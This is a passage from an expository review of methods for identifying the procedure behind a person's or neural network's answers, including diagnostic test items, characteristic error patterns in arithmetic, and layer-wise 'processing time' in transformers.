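Moshagen and Hilbig then simulated 1,000 people who used a strategy that was not on the list, choosing the first option to reach three favorable clues. The method should have left all of them unclassified, but it assigned about 85% to one of the candidates, split almost evenly between weighing the clues and following the best one. The usual measure of confidence did not reveal these errors, because in over 99% of cases the evidence favored the winner over the runner-up by more than 3 to 1.

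Their remedy is to check whether a person's departures from the winning strategy look like random slips. If the person really uses that strategy, departures should be about equally common on all types of item. When Moshagen and Hilbig rejected strategies that failed this test, they correctly left 95.5% of the people with the unlisted strategy unclassified, but also 6% to 10% of the people who did use a listed strategy. Given enough items, the same test would reject Rule IV for the child who looks only at distance. That child agrees with Rule IV whenever the side with more distance goes down and disagrees whenever the side with more weight does, so the errors all fall on one type of item.

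### Networks with equal scores

Diagnostic items also work for neural networks, but a network's answers may not be independent evidence. Unless its output involves random sampling, a network gives the same answer every time it receives the same input, so repeating an item adds no evidence. Its errors on similar items may also have a common cause. Three agreeing answers from a network can therefore be much weaker evidence than 729 to 1.

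McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, gave an early example of how ordinary test items can miss large differences between models. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final classifier and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

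One shortcut for this task is to answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, the 100 copies scored between 0% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The average was 19%, so the typical copy gave the shortcut's answer most of the time.

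The copies that did best on swaps did not necessarily compute who did what to whom. If they had, they should also have rejected the inference from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers". No copy scored above 4% on pairs of this kind. The swap results are good evidence that many copies relied on overlapping words, but they don't show how the others reached their answers.

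The copies' weights provide some evidence that the difference is real. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 copies by whether a path of low error connects their weights. These groups were essentially the same as those they got by sorting the copies by their scores on the overlap items.

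### Testing for a map

Under some candidate algorithms, the network keeps track of a state, such as a position on a map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed diagnostic items for such candidates in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for routes through Manhattan, partly based on taxi rides. The transformers predicted legal next turns nearly all the time, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time.

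Legal moves are weak evidence that a network keeps track of anything. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead, to the shortest sequence that is legal from one but not the other. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about finite-state machines, guarantees that such a sequence exists for any two distinct states.

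Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination are in the same state, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes are in different states, the network should identify the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. A transformer trained on shortest routes passed the first test for only 10% of states and found only 20% of the distinguishing continuations. One trained on random walks passed the first test half the time and found nearly all of them.

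The scores on these tests also predicted how well the transformers handled detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the first transformer fell from 99% to 69%. The transformer trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of the turns. So a network can often fail the same-state test and still produce mostly valid routes. The test is strict because a continuation counts as allowed only if the network gives each of its turns a probability above 1%, and the same continuation can meet that threshold after one route but miss it after another.

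Failing these tests is evidence against one candidate, a procedure that works out the current intersection and then consults a single consistent map. It doesn't show which procedure the network uses instead.

Two later works extend the approach. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a test that repeatedly trains a model a little further on small invented datasets and checks whether it extends them in a way that respects the supposed states. A model whose procedure is built around those states should treat two inputs with the same state alike, even in a new task. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) reports that transformers trained to solve search problems from records of earlier attempts treated the same state differently depending on the history that led to it. Changing the attention mechanism to block access to that history restored judgments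 based on the state alone, which suggests that the history caused the problem, not the difficulty of the states.

### Counting or nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task around two candidates, much as Siegler had done with the balance scale. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either had properly nested brackets, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A transformer could therefore learn either to count the brackets or to check the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kinds.

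The diagnostic items were 1,000 strings, such as )(, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting. A model would accept all of them if it only counted brackets and reject all of them if it checked the nesting. Most of the transformers either accepted nearly all of these strings or rejected most of them. Transformers with a single layer never learned to check the nesting, while deeper ones could learn either rule, depending partly on their random starting weights.

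Li and colleagues found a similar split in 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. In training, the models could get the right answer by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. For "The dog that can bark has slept", the first rule gives "Can the dog that bark has slept?" and the second gives "Has the dog that can bark slept?"

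### When an unusual item changes the procedure

A small third group of bracket transformers followed neither rule on the diagnostic strings. They accepted exactly the strings that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it would be right only 75% of the time: it accepts every properly nested string, but also half of the strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

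This is direct evidence for the main objection to diagnostic items, which is that an unusual input may trigger a different procedure from the one the network uses on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that the transformers learned the first-bracket rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar kinds of string. Other one-layer transformers did seem to use the same rule for part of their training before they settled on counting. The transformers in the group all had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which shrinks weights the network doesn't need. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same diagnostic strings to measure which algorithm each of 30 transformers had learned. The objection is weaker there because all 30 had two or three layers and were trained with some weight decay.

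The objection also applies to tests on people. Jekel and colleagues warn that people will use a strategy less than they would in daily life if the test items put it at a disadvantage.

Testing a network on misnested brackets shows directly how it responds to them, but using the result to infer how it handles ordinary strings requires a reason to think it handles both in the same way. Li and colleagues found one such reason in many of the deeper transformers. Some attention heads in these models tracked nesting violations on ordinary strings, and the models usually went on to reject misnested strings.

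Researchers can start from an ordinary input and change only the feature on which the candidates disagree. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models that track a set of objects through a series of reorderings. They compared pairs of series that differed only in the first step. Some candidate algorithms first compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. If a model uses one of these, the result should depend on whether the changed step alters that property. Both series in a pair are ordinary inputs, but the researchers had to intervene on the model's activations to see the difference.

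Even a small change to an input may make it very different from the network's training data. The string `)(` differs from `()` only in the order of its two brackets, but the training data had no incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

Some diagnostic items lie within the training distribution. If two candidates are each right on at least 99% of ordinary inputs, they can disagree on at most 2% of them. Diagnostic items are therefore rare in an ordinary test, but a researcher who knows the candidates can search for them. For example, the tightly packed lists on which some of Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks failed are within the distribution, since random sampling occasionally produces one.

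Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found diagnostic items among ordinary inputs. They trained transformers to track reorderings over 100 steps. With four objects, which have 24 possible arrangements, the transformers tracked the exact arrangement for the first few steps, but then their accuracy settled at about 8.3%, or 1 in 12. This is the accuracy expected from a procedure that determines only whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then guesses among the 12 arrangements that remain possible.

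The order of the steps affects the exact arrangement but not whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so Zhang and Li shuffled the earlier steps. In 28 training runs on seven tasks of this kind, shuffling barely changed the output probabilities beyond the point where exact tracking stopped. Each step in training was random and independent, so a shuffled series is as likely to occur as the original, and the objection about unusual inputs doesn't apply. Zhang and Li caution that small changes in the output don't prove that the transformers ignore order completely.

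A network's probabilities or logits can separate candidates, such as the clock and the pizza, that give the same answer to an ordinary input. Zhang and Li also used probabilities to check that their transformers were guessing. In one task, there were 12 arrangements in three classes of four. A transformer chose the correct class 99.96% of the time and the correct arrangement 24.98% of the time, and it spread its probability almost evenly over the four arrangements in the class. A transformer that confidently picked one of the four each time, and was usually wrong, could have had the same accuracy.

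*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on graded outputs. In one of its tasks, a transformer predicts the color of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. A memorizing candidate assumes that the urn is one of those from training, while a generalizing candidate assumes that any mixture of colors is possible. Suppose training had only two urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 80%, and the draws so far are red, red and blue. Both candidates make red the more likely next color, but the memorizing candidate gives it a probability of 68% and the generalizing candidate gives it 60%.

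Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance *d* from the network's predictions *h* to those of the generalizing candidate *G* and the memorizing candidate *M*, and combined them into one score:

½ × (1 + (*d*(*h*, *G*) − *d*(*h*, *M*)) / *d*(*G*, *M*)).

The score is 0 if the network's predictions match the generalizing candidate and 1 if they match the memorizing one. Transformers trained on few urns scored near 1, and those trained on many scored near 0. Those trained on an intermediate number generalized at first and shifted to memorizing later in training. A weighted average of the two candidates' predictions matched the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes four candidates for a similar task with sequences of states. They differ in whether they memorize or generalize, and in whether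 they use the frequencies of single states or of pairs.

Graded outputs can also show where a network matches a candidate algorithm less closely. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to infer a hidden state from a series of noisy signals. Up to the training length of 20, the uncertainty in its predictions differed from that of the exact calculation by less than 0.0001 bits on average. At length 30, the difference was 0.0125 bits, which is more than 100 times larger but still small, and a test that only scored answers as right or wrong might have missed it.

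Even a perfect match does not show how the network computes its probabilities, because the exact calculation, like the memorizing and generalizing candidates, specifies only what those probabilities should be.

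## Error signatures: what wrong answers reveal about the procedure

Correct procedures agree on every answer, but faulty ones go wrong in different ways. A child who answers 26 for 52 − 38 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, since 8 − 2 is 6 and 5 − 3 is 2. A child who answers 24 has probably borrowed ten to make 12 − 8, then forgotten to reduce the 5 to 4.

| Procedure | 52 − 38 | 58 − 32 |
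|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 14 | 26 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 26 | 26 |
| Borrow without reducing the tens | 24 | 26 |

The second problem needs no borrowing, so all three procedures give 26. All three children would get full marks on a test containing only such problems.

### Bugs and slips

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call a child's errors systematic if some procedure would produce them. A *bug* is a precisely defined faulty version of the correct procedure, so anyone who claims that a child has a bug is predicting which problems the child will get wrong and which digits the child will write. A *slip* is an unintended action that follows no such procedure. Their group had used two computer programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, to analyze several thousand pupils' subtraction tests, and by then was finding few new bugs.

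Predicting the digits makes each wrong answer much stronger evidence. Suppose a child departs from any procedure 10% of the time, and a slip is equally likely to produce any of the nine wrong digits in a column. A particular wrong digit then has a probability of about 0.011 under the correct procedure and 0.9 under a bug that predicts it, so it favors the bug by 81 to 1. On a balance-scale item with two possible answers, the same error rate gave only 9 to 1.

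Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. When a column added up to more than 9, he wrote down the carried 1 and dropped the units digit. For 2975 + 1828, the columns from the right add up to 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he answered 3191. This sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing only the 4 of 48 for 8 × 6, which is good evidence that his procedure was at fault. But he added 17 + 8 correctly, perhaps by counting up, so the bug does not explain all his answers.

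Different bugs can also produce the same wrong answer. One bug on Brown and VanLehn's list affects only columns with a zero on top, where the child writes the bottom digit. For 50 − 27, this gives 37, and so does taking the smaller digit from the larger. The problem 52 − 38 separates the two bugs, because a child with the zero bug can still answer it correctly, while taking the smaller digit from the larger gives 26. Identifying a procedure from wrong answers therefore depends on well-chosen problems just as much as identifying it from correct ones.

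Repair theory is meant to explain why children have these bugs and not others. It removes a rule from the correct procedure and predicts what a child would do without it. Without the rule for borrowing, a child gets stuck at 2 − 8 and has to improvise. Swapping the digits gives 26, and writing zero in that column gives 20. Without the rule for reducing the next column, the child never gets stuck and answers 24. Brown and VanLehn also required that the theory not generate procedures no child would follow, a sensible guard against a theory that can fit anything. They acknowledged that there were still known faults in the part of the theory that removes rules.

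Young and O'Shea offered a simpler explanation in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*. They wrote subtraction as a set of rules and made small changes, such as omitting a rule or adding one from another kind of arithmetic. In more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds, these changes accounted for about two thirds of the errors that did not come from misremembered number facts. So researchers can often agree on a child's faulty procedure but disagree about where it came from. Many children fit no known procedure. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that the diagnostic programs failed for about half of the children they analyzed.

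### Testing for signatures instead of success

Some psychologists who compare people, animals and machines have argued that researchers should look for signatures, meaning characteristic errors, biases and limits, instead of only asking whether the subject can solve a problem. They reason that many processes can lead to success, while fewer would produce a particular pattern of mistakes. This is true of 52 − 38, but errors are more informative than successes only when the candidate procedures predict different errors.

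Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like systems, which also match people's errors, their uncertainty and the variation among them. They warn that a system could make human-like judgments with entirely different internal representations. Language models learn from text written by people, so they might reproduce a common human mistake without using the procedure behind it.

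### Long sums: shifted digits and borderline carries

Language models make mistakes like a pupil's when they add long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models from 2024 and 2025 to add 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, writing only the answer. All six became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most of their errors were of two kinds.

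In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would meet this test about 0.002% of the time.

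The other kind involves a borderline carry, where a column's total, including any carry into it, is 9 (just short of a carry) or 10 (just enough for one). Bie and colleagues counted an answer as a borderline error if its first wrong digit from the left was one too high and the column to the right of that digit totaled 9, or one too low and that column totaled 10. Answering 39 to 10 + 19 is an example. In random sums, about one column in five is borderline, so an off-by-one error in a random place and direction would meet this definition only about one time in ten.

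Carrying errors and misaligned numbers together made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly got borderline carries wrong, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers, a difference that a total score would not show.

The sizes of the shifts are evidence of how the models represent numbers. The Gemini models and Gemma 3, which represent each digit as a separate token, usually shifted a number by one place. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits in threes, most often shifted it by three places. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes, and it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. These errors look like mistakes in matching up tokens, which written addition with one digit per column doesn't require.

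Bie and colleagues tested whether a network gets each borderline carry wrong with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If so, it gets a sum with *n* borderline carries right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 46% for *p* = 5% and *n* = 15. They took sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, chose *p* to match each model's error rate, and checked where the first failure came. The predicted probability of exactly *i* successes before the first failure is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. This fitted Gemma 3 well and most of the other models roughly, though several models did better on the last borderline carry than predicted. The position of the first failure is more informative than a drop in accuracy on longer sums, because many kinds of error would cause that drop.

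### A carry that is almost 1

A network that writes its answer from left to right needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that the network estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds down. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

They define the *carry potential* Φ at a position from the columns to its right. It is the sum of the next column's digits divided by 10, plus the sum of the following column's digits divided by 100, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. If the network's estimate of Φ has a random error with standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong carry is

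Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. Errors should therefore be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare in between. Qwen3-4B's errors followed this pattern. With σ at about 0.05, the formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. At that noise level, the carry would almost never be wrong at Φ = 1.51, but it would be wrong about 2% of the time at 1.90 and 34% of the time at 1.98.

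This account would also explain the borderline errors in *AI-rithmetic*. When two numbers are added, a column that totals 9 gives a Φ between 0.9 and 1, and a column that totals 10 gives a Φ between 1 and 1.1. Among columns that total 9, errors should become more common as the digits further right get larger, whereas a single probability *p* for every borderline carry would predict no such increase. If σ is 0.05, the error rate would rise from 2% at Φ = 0.90 to 42% at Φ = 0.99. Sorting the borderline errors of larger models by Φ would show which description fits the errors better.

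Measurements inside Qwen3-4B also suggest that the carry is the weak step. Wen and colleagues trained probes to read the column sum and the carry from the last layer, and combining the two readings gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Using the true carry instead of the probe's reading raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. These are only probe readings, so they don't show that the network itself adds by combining the two quantities.

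### From memorized products to a bag of heuristics

Larger models can make fewer errors and different ones. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested seven sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on all products of two numbers up to 99. Sato measured each model's *zero-error horizon*, the largest *n* for which the model gets every product of numbers up to *n* right. The two largest models were both right 98.6% of the time, but their horizons were 33 and 42.

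The smallest model gave 2 for 1 × 1. The next one gave 42 for 1 × 21, as if it had recalled a neighboring entry in a table. The 32-billion-parameter model's first error was 1006 for 34 × 29. The correct answer is 986, so the last digit was right and the answer was off by exactly 20. Sato calls an error structured if it is off by a multiple of 10, up to 100. The share of structured errors rose from 58% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest. In a statistical model fitted to all the answers, the disadvantage of problems with carries also grew with model size, even though overall accuracy improved. This analysis counted a problem as having a carry if any digit of one number times any digit of the other was at least 10.

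Sato reads these results as a shift from memorizing products to calculating them. They count against simple recall in the larger models, since a stored answer should not depend on how many carries the problem involves. But structured errors are weaker evidence for long multiplication than they may seem, because any procedure that works out the last digit separately and estimates the rest would also produce them.

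Working mainly with Llama models, Nikankin and colleagues found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that an arithmetic problem activates many separate mechanisms, each unreliable on its own, which together favor the correct answer. They called this a "bag of heuristics". One heuristic might favor answers in a certain range, and another might favor answers that end in a certain digit. When some heuristics fail, a wrong answer can still have the right last digit or roughly the right size.

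Later work suggests that the bag of heuristics is more orderly, at least in some models. Researchers traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku to one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit, and Wen and colleagues found column sums and carries in Qwen3-4B. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Nikankin and colleagues' results. As Bie and colleagues point out, that study covered only answers that fit in a single token, which the network has to produce all at once. Qwen3-4B writes one digit per token and can work on one column at a time. Whether a bag of heuristics counts as an algorithm also depends partly on how finely one describes it. If the same few quantities combine in the same way on every problem, the bag fits the definition used here.

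### Imprecise attention as a rival explanation

Errors may reveal little about the algorithm if they come from imprecision that would disturb any algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue for such an explanation in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. At each step of a long repetitive task, a network needs only a few of the earlier tokens. If its attention also gives a little weight to the others, small errors build up as the text gets longer, and the network outputs a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold.

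They assume that the error can point in *q* independent directions, follows a normal distribution in each, and grows in proportion to the length *c* of the task. The probability of a correct answer then depends only on *q* and a noise rate *r*. For *q* = 2 their formula reduces to

1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

The curve differs clearly from the curve for steps that fail independently. The table compares the two, with *r* = 0.0004 and the independent error rate chosen so that both give 63% at length 50.

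| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating attention errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 98% |
| 50 | 63% | 63% |
| 100 | 40% | 22% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including reversing lists, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The formula fitted nearly all the results well. The Tower of Hanoi prompt contained a simple rule for choosing every move, but accuracy still collapsed on long solutions. So at least part of that collapse comes from errors in carrying out the steps rather than from failing to find a method.

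The fit is weaker evidence about attention itself. Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula fits about equally well if the errors are uncorrelated and build up more slowly, although *q* is then larger and harder to interpret. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every digit with its place by turning the numbers into polynomials, and it then multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Clearer labels should help attention find the right digits, but the new prompt also changed the procedure.

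Raju and Netrapalli say that independent errors at each output token fit their data badly. This may still be consistent with Bie and colleagues' results, because the two groups measured different things. Raju and Netrapalli looked at how total accuracy changed with length, which includes misalignments that can ruin a whole answer. Bie and colleagues kept the number of borderline carries fixed and left out sums that failed in other ways. Borderline carries could fail almost independently even if errors as a whole are not independent.

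The formula failed completely only for plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. When they told it to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed series of steps, the formula fitted again. So even in the noise account, an irregular error rate can indicate that the procedure has changed.

The errors that noise causes depend on which step it affects. In addition, noise in a carry produces digits that are off by one, and noise in lining up the place values produces shifted sums. We wouldn't expect either error from a table of stored answers. The overall error rate may mainly reflect how noisy the network is, but the kinds of errors can still reveal what it computes along the way.

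### A wrong procedure or a noisy one

Psychologists can repeat a problem to see whether a child makes the same mistake again. A network that doesn't sample its output at random would give the same answer each time, so the researcher has to change the problem slightly instead. "Noise" in such a network means inaccuracy that varies from one input to the next for reasons unrelated to the task.

| Observation | Wrong procedure | Right procedure with noise |
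|---|---|---|
| Place of the errors | Wherever the faulty step applies | Mostly where a small inaccuracy changes the answer |
| Direction | Usually the same | Often both |
| Longer problems | Errors start as soon as the faulty step comes up | Errors become more common as the steps add up |
| Same problem in other words | Usually the same error | The error may disappear |

The borderline errors suggest noise, because they go in both directions and cluster at column totals of 9 and 10. A network that never carried would write digits that were too low, and it would fail at a total of 17 as surely as at 10. Sato's tests also suggest noise, because the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a horizon of 26 with one wording and 43 with another. Many of its early errors therefore cannot come from a fixed misconception about multiplication. Misalignments are harder to classify. They happen only some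 of the time, as slips do, but in every model except GPT-5 they nearly always moved the first number to the left, which looks more like a bias.

A wrong procedure can also produce errors that look like noise when carries are borderline. Baeumel and colleagues, cited by Bie and colleagues, attributed these errors in smaller models to failing to anticipate carries that cascade through several columns. Suppose a network looks only one column ahead when it computes the hundreds digit. In 146 + 253, the tens add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units, which the network has not looked at. In 141 + 260, the tens add up to 10, so they produce a carry whatever the units are.

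The two sums have Φ values of 0.99 and 1.01 at the hundreds digit. A network with a noisy estimate of Φ should make errors about equally often on both kinds of sum, while one that looks only one column ahead should fail only on the first kind. *AI-rithmetic* counts both as borderline, so its combined error rate can't distinguish these explanations. Comparing the error rates for each kind would, if the sums are long enough for the model to make mistakes.

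### Errors that come from the training text

Some errors depend more on the answer than on the steps that lead to it. For example, GPT-4 did far better at counting 30 letters than 29, presumably because "30" is the more common string. A counting procedure should do slightly worse on 30, since it takes one more step.

A model can get a problem wrong because the correct answer is rare in its training text, and this might be mistaken for a flaw in its procedure, such as a counting bug that appears only when the answer is 29. Researchers can check for this by comparing problems that need almost the same steps but have answers of very different frequency, and by seeing whether the wrong answers tend to be common strings. Long random sums largely avoid the problem because their answers have almost certainly never appeared in the training text.

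How often a question appears in text can matter too. Sato counted how often each product appeared in a large collection of web text and compared this with whether each Qwen2.5 model got it right. The correlation fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. This fits a shift away from memorizing, but the largest model got only 141 of the 9,801 products wrong, and so few errors limit how strong any correlation can be.

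### When there are almost no errors to study

A model that makes no errors has no error signature, and a very accurate model's few errors may come from something other than the procedure being studied. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually added the numbers with a short program. Its remaining errors came from not using the program or from copying the result incorrectly, so they are not evidence of how the model adds.

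Researchers can get more errors by giving the model harder problems. Sato found that GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right, but answered 10314 instead of 10414 for 127 × 82. Forgetting one carry in 254 + 10160, the last step of long multiplication, would produce exactly this error, but so could many other procedures. To tell them apart, a researcher would need many errors on problems just beyond the range the model gets right. On much harder problems, the model might switch to another procedure, as Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done on long sums.

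Another option is to disturb the network until it fails, as Zhong and colleagues did when they cut a pizza network down to one circle. Wen and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B's activations in the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2. Cases near the threshold needed smaller pushes to switch to the neighboring digit than cases far from it. Random noise is less useful because it may damage parts of the network unrelated to the carry.

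A researcher with access to the logits may be able to tell procedures apart without any wrong answers. The *logit margin* is the correct token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens. It can vary even when every answer is right, as it does in the pizza algorithm. If a network uses a noisy estimate of Φ, the margin between neighboring digits should shrink as Φ approaches a whole number. There would be no reason to expect this if the network computed each carry exactly.

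## Processing time measured in layers

Response times can distinguish strategies even when every answer is right. In 1972, the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman used them to study how people add single digits. *A Componential Model for Mental Addition* (Widaman, Geary and colleagues, 1989) describes Groen and Parkman's idea as a mental counter that a person sets once and then raises one unit at a time. The person could start from zero or from either of the two numbers, and the number of counts depends on the starting point. For 2 + 9, starting from the larger number takes two counts, starting from the smaller takes nine, and starting from zero takes eleven.

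First graders' times rose by about 400 ms for each unit of the smaller number, as they should if children count on from the larger one. Adults' times rose by only 20 ms per unit. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually recall the sum and count only when recall fails, on 5% of problems. At 400 ms per count, this would produce the average increase of 20 ms per unit. Sums of two equal numbers, such as 4 + 4, took the same time whatever their size, which also suggests recall.

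Other procedures can explain the same times. Someone might picture the numbers as lengths and move the shorter one to the end of the longer one, which would also take longer as the smaller number increases. Widaman and colleagues timed 23 students on 800 addition problems and found that the product of the two numbers predicted their times best, which fits a search through a network of stored facts. Over the 100 sums of two digits from 0 to 9, the smaller number and the product have a correlation of 0.96, so most problems barely distinguish these explanations. Comparing 8 + 3 with 4 + 3 distinguishes them better, because counting on takes three counts for both but the products are 24 and 12. Averaging also mixes problems that a person solved in different ways, which Siegler later showed can be seriously misleading.

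### Scanning a list in memory

In the 1960s, Saul Sternberg applied similar reasoning to memory. People memorized up to six digits, then saw another digit and pressed a button to show whether it was on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 ms, which suggests that people compare the new digit with one stored digit at a time. The increase was the same whether or not the new digit was on the list. A search that stopped at a match would cover about half the list when the digit was on it, so Sternberg concluded that the search always continued to the end.

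In Sternberg's *additive factors* method, the researcher looks for separate stages by varying two features of the task and checking whether their effects on response time add together. If blurring the new digit adds 60 ms however long the list is, it seems to slow a stage outside the comparisons, such as recognizing the digit. If it adds 10 ms for every digit on the list, it probably slows the comparisons themselves.

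James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that people could produce the same straight line by starting all the comparisons at once. Suppose the comparisons share a fixed capacity, so that each of six runs at a sixth of full speed. Whenever one finishes, the others take over its share. If the time for each comparison varies randomly with an exponential distribution, the wait for the next one to finish averages 38 ms however many are left. Six digits then take 6 × 38 ms on average, as in a serial search, and the spread of the response times is also identical. Parallel comparisons that don't share capacity are easier to recognize, because each extra digit adds less time than the one before.

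Townsend and others also developed experimental designs that can distinguish serial from parallel processes. Suppose a task involves two processes, each taking 100 ms when easy and 200 ms when hard. The researcher makes neither, one or both hard.

| How the two processes run | Both easy | One hard | Both hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |
| Together, and the person needs both results | 100 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
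| Together, and the person needs only one result | 100 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms |

The delays add up only in the serial case. The design assumes that making one process harder doesn't change the speed of the other, which may not be true if they share capacity.

### The layer where the answer settles

A transformer runs every input through the same number of layers. The time it takes to produce a token depends on the hardware and the length of the text, but not on how hard the question is. (A model that writes out its reasoning can spend more tokens on a hard question, which gives a different latency proxy.)

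Researchers instead look for the layer at which the answer appears and stays. They convert the activations after each layer ℓ into an answer *a*(ℓ). If the last layer is *L*, the *solution layer* is the smallest *s* for which

*a*(ℓ) = *a*(*L*) for every ℓ from *s* to *L*.

Suppose the readings from a six-layer network for 7 + 5 are 11, 12, 10, 12, 12 and 12. The solution layer is 4 rather than 2, because the reading changes to 10 at layer 3 and stays at 12 from layer 4 on. Some researchers define the solution layer using the correct answer instead of the network's final answer, which gives the same result when the network is right.

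The simplest way to get the readings is the *logit lens*, which takes the residual stream after a layer and converts it into logits the same way the network does after its final layer. The *tuned lens* first adjusts the residual stream with a linear map, which researchers train for each layer to make the resulting logits match the network's final output.

The choice of readout can shift the solution layer. Early layers may store information in a format that the final conversion can't decode, so the logit lens may detect the answer in a later layer than the one where it first appears. A trained readout can detect it earlier, but like any probe, it may detect information that the network doesn't use. If it is linear, it can also miss an answer stored in a nonlinear form.

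Later layers may also do little more than make the network more confident. This doesn't affect the solution layer as long as the top answer stays the same, but it does affect a measure based on how far the probability has moved. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, found that language models completed 90% of the change in a word's log probability in the last fifth of the layers for most words. The solution layer is less reliable when two answers are nearly tied, because a tiny change in a late layer can then move it to the end of the network.

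The solution layer measures how many steps have to happen in sequence, which can differ greatly from the total amount of work. Attention can compare one token with all the earlier ones in a single layer, so a transformer could search a list of six digits in as many layers as a list of two. A solution layer that stays the same for longer lists therefore would not show that the transformer had stored the answer.

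### Fitting a linear rule to examples

Linear regression is a good test case because the candidate algorithms have known rates of progress. Each prompt contains input-output pairs, (**x**₁, *y*₁), (**x**₂, *y*₂) and so on. Each *y* is a weighted sum of the numbers in **x**, with weights **w** that change from prompt to prompt. The network has to predict *y* for a new **x**, which requires working out the weights or doing something equivalent.

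Let *X* be the matrix with one example **x** in each row, **y** the list of outputs, and *S* = *X*ᵀ*X*. If there are enough examples, the exact least-squares solution is **w** = *S*⁻¹*X*ᵀ**y**. Three candidate algorithms reach this solution or come close to it.

- Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error: **w**ₖ₊₁ = **w**ₖ − η(*S***w**ₖ − *X*ᵀ**y**), where η is the step size.
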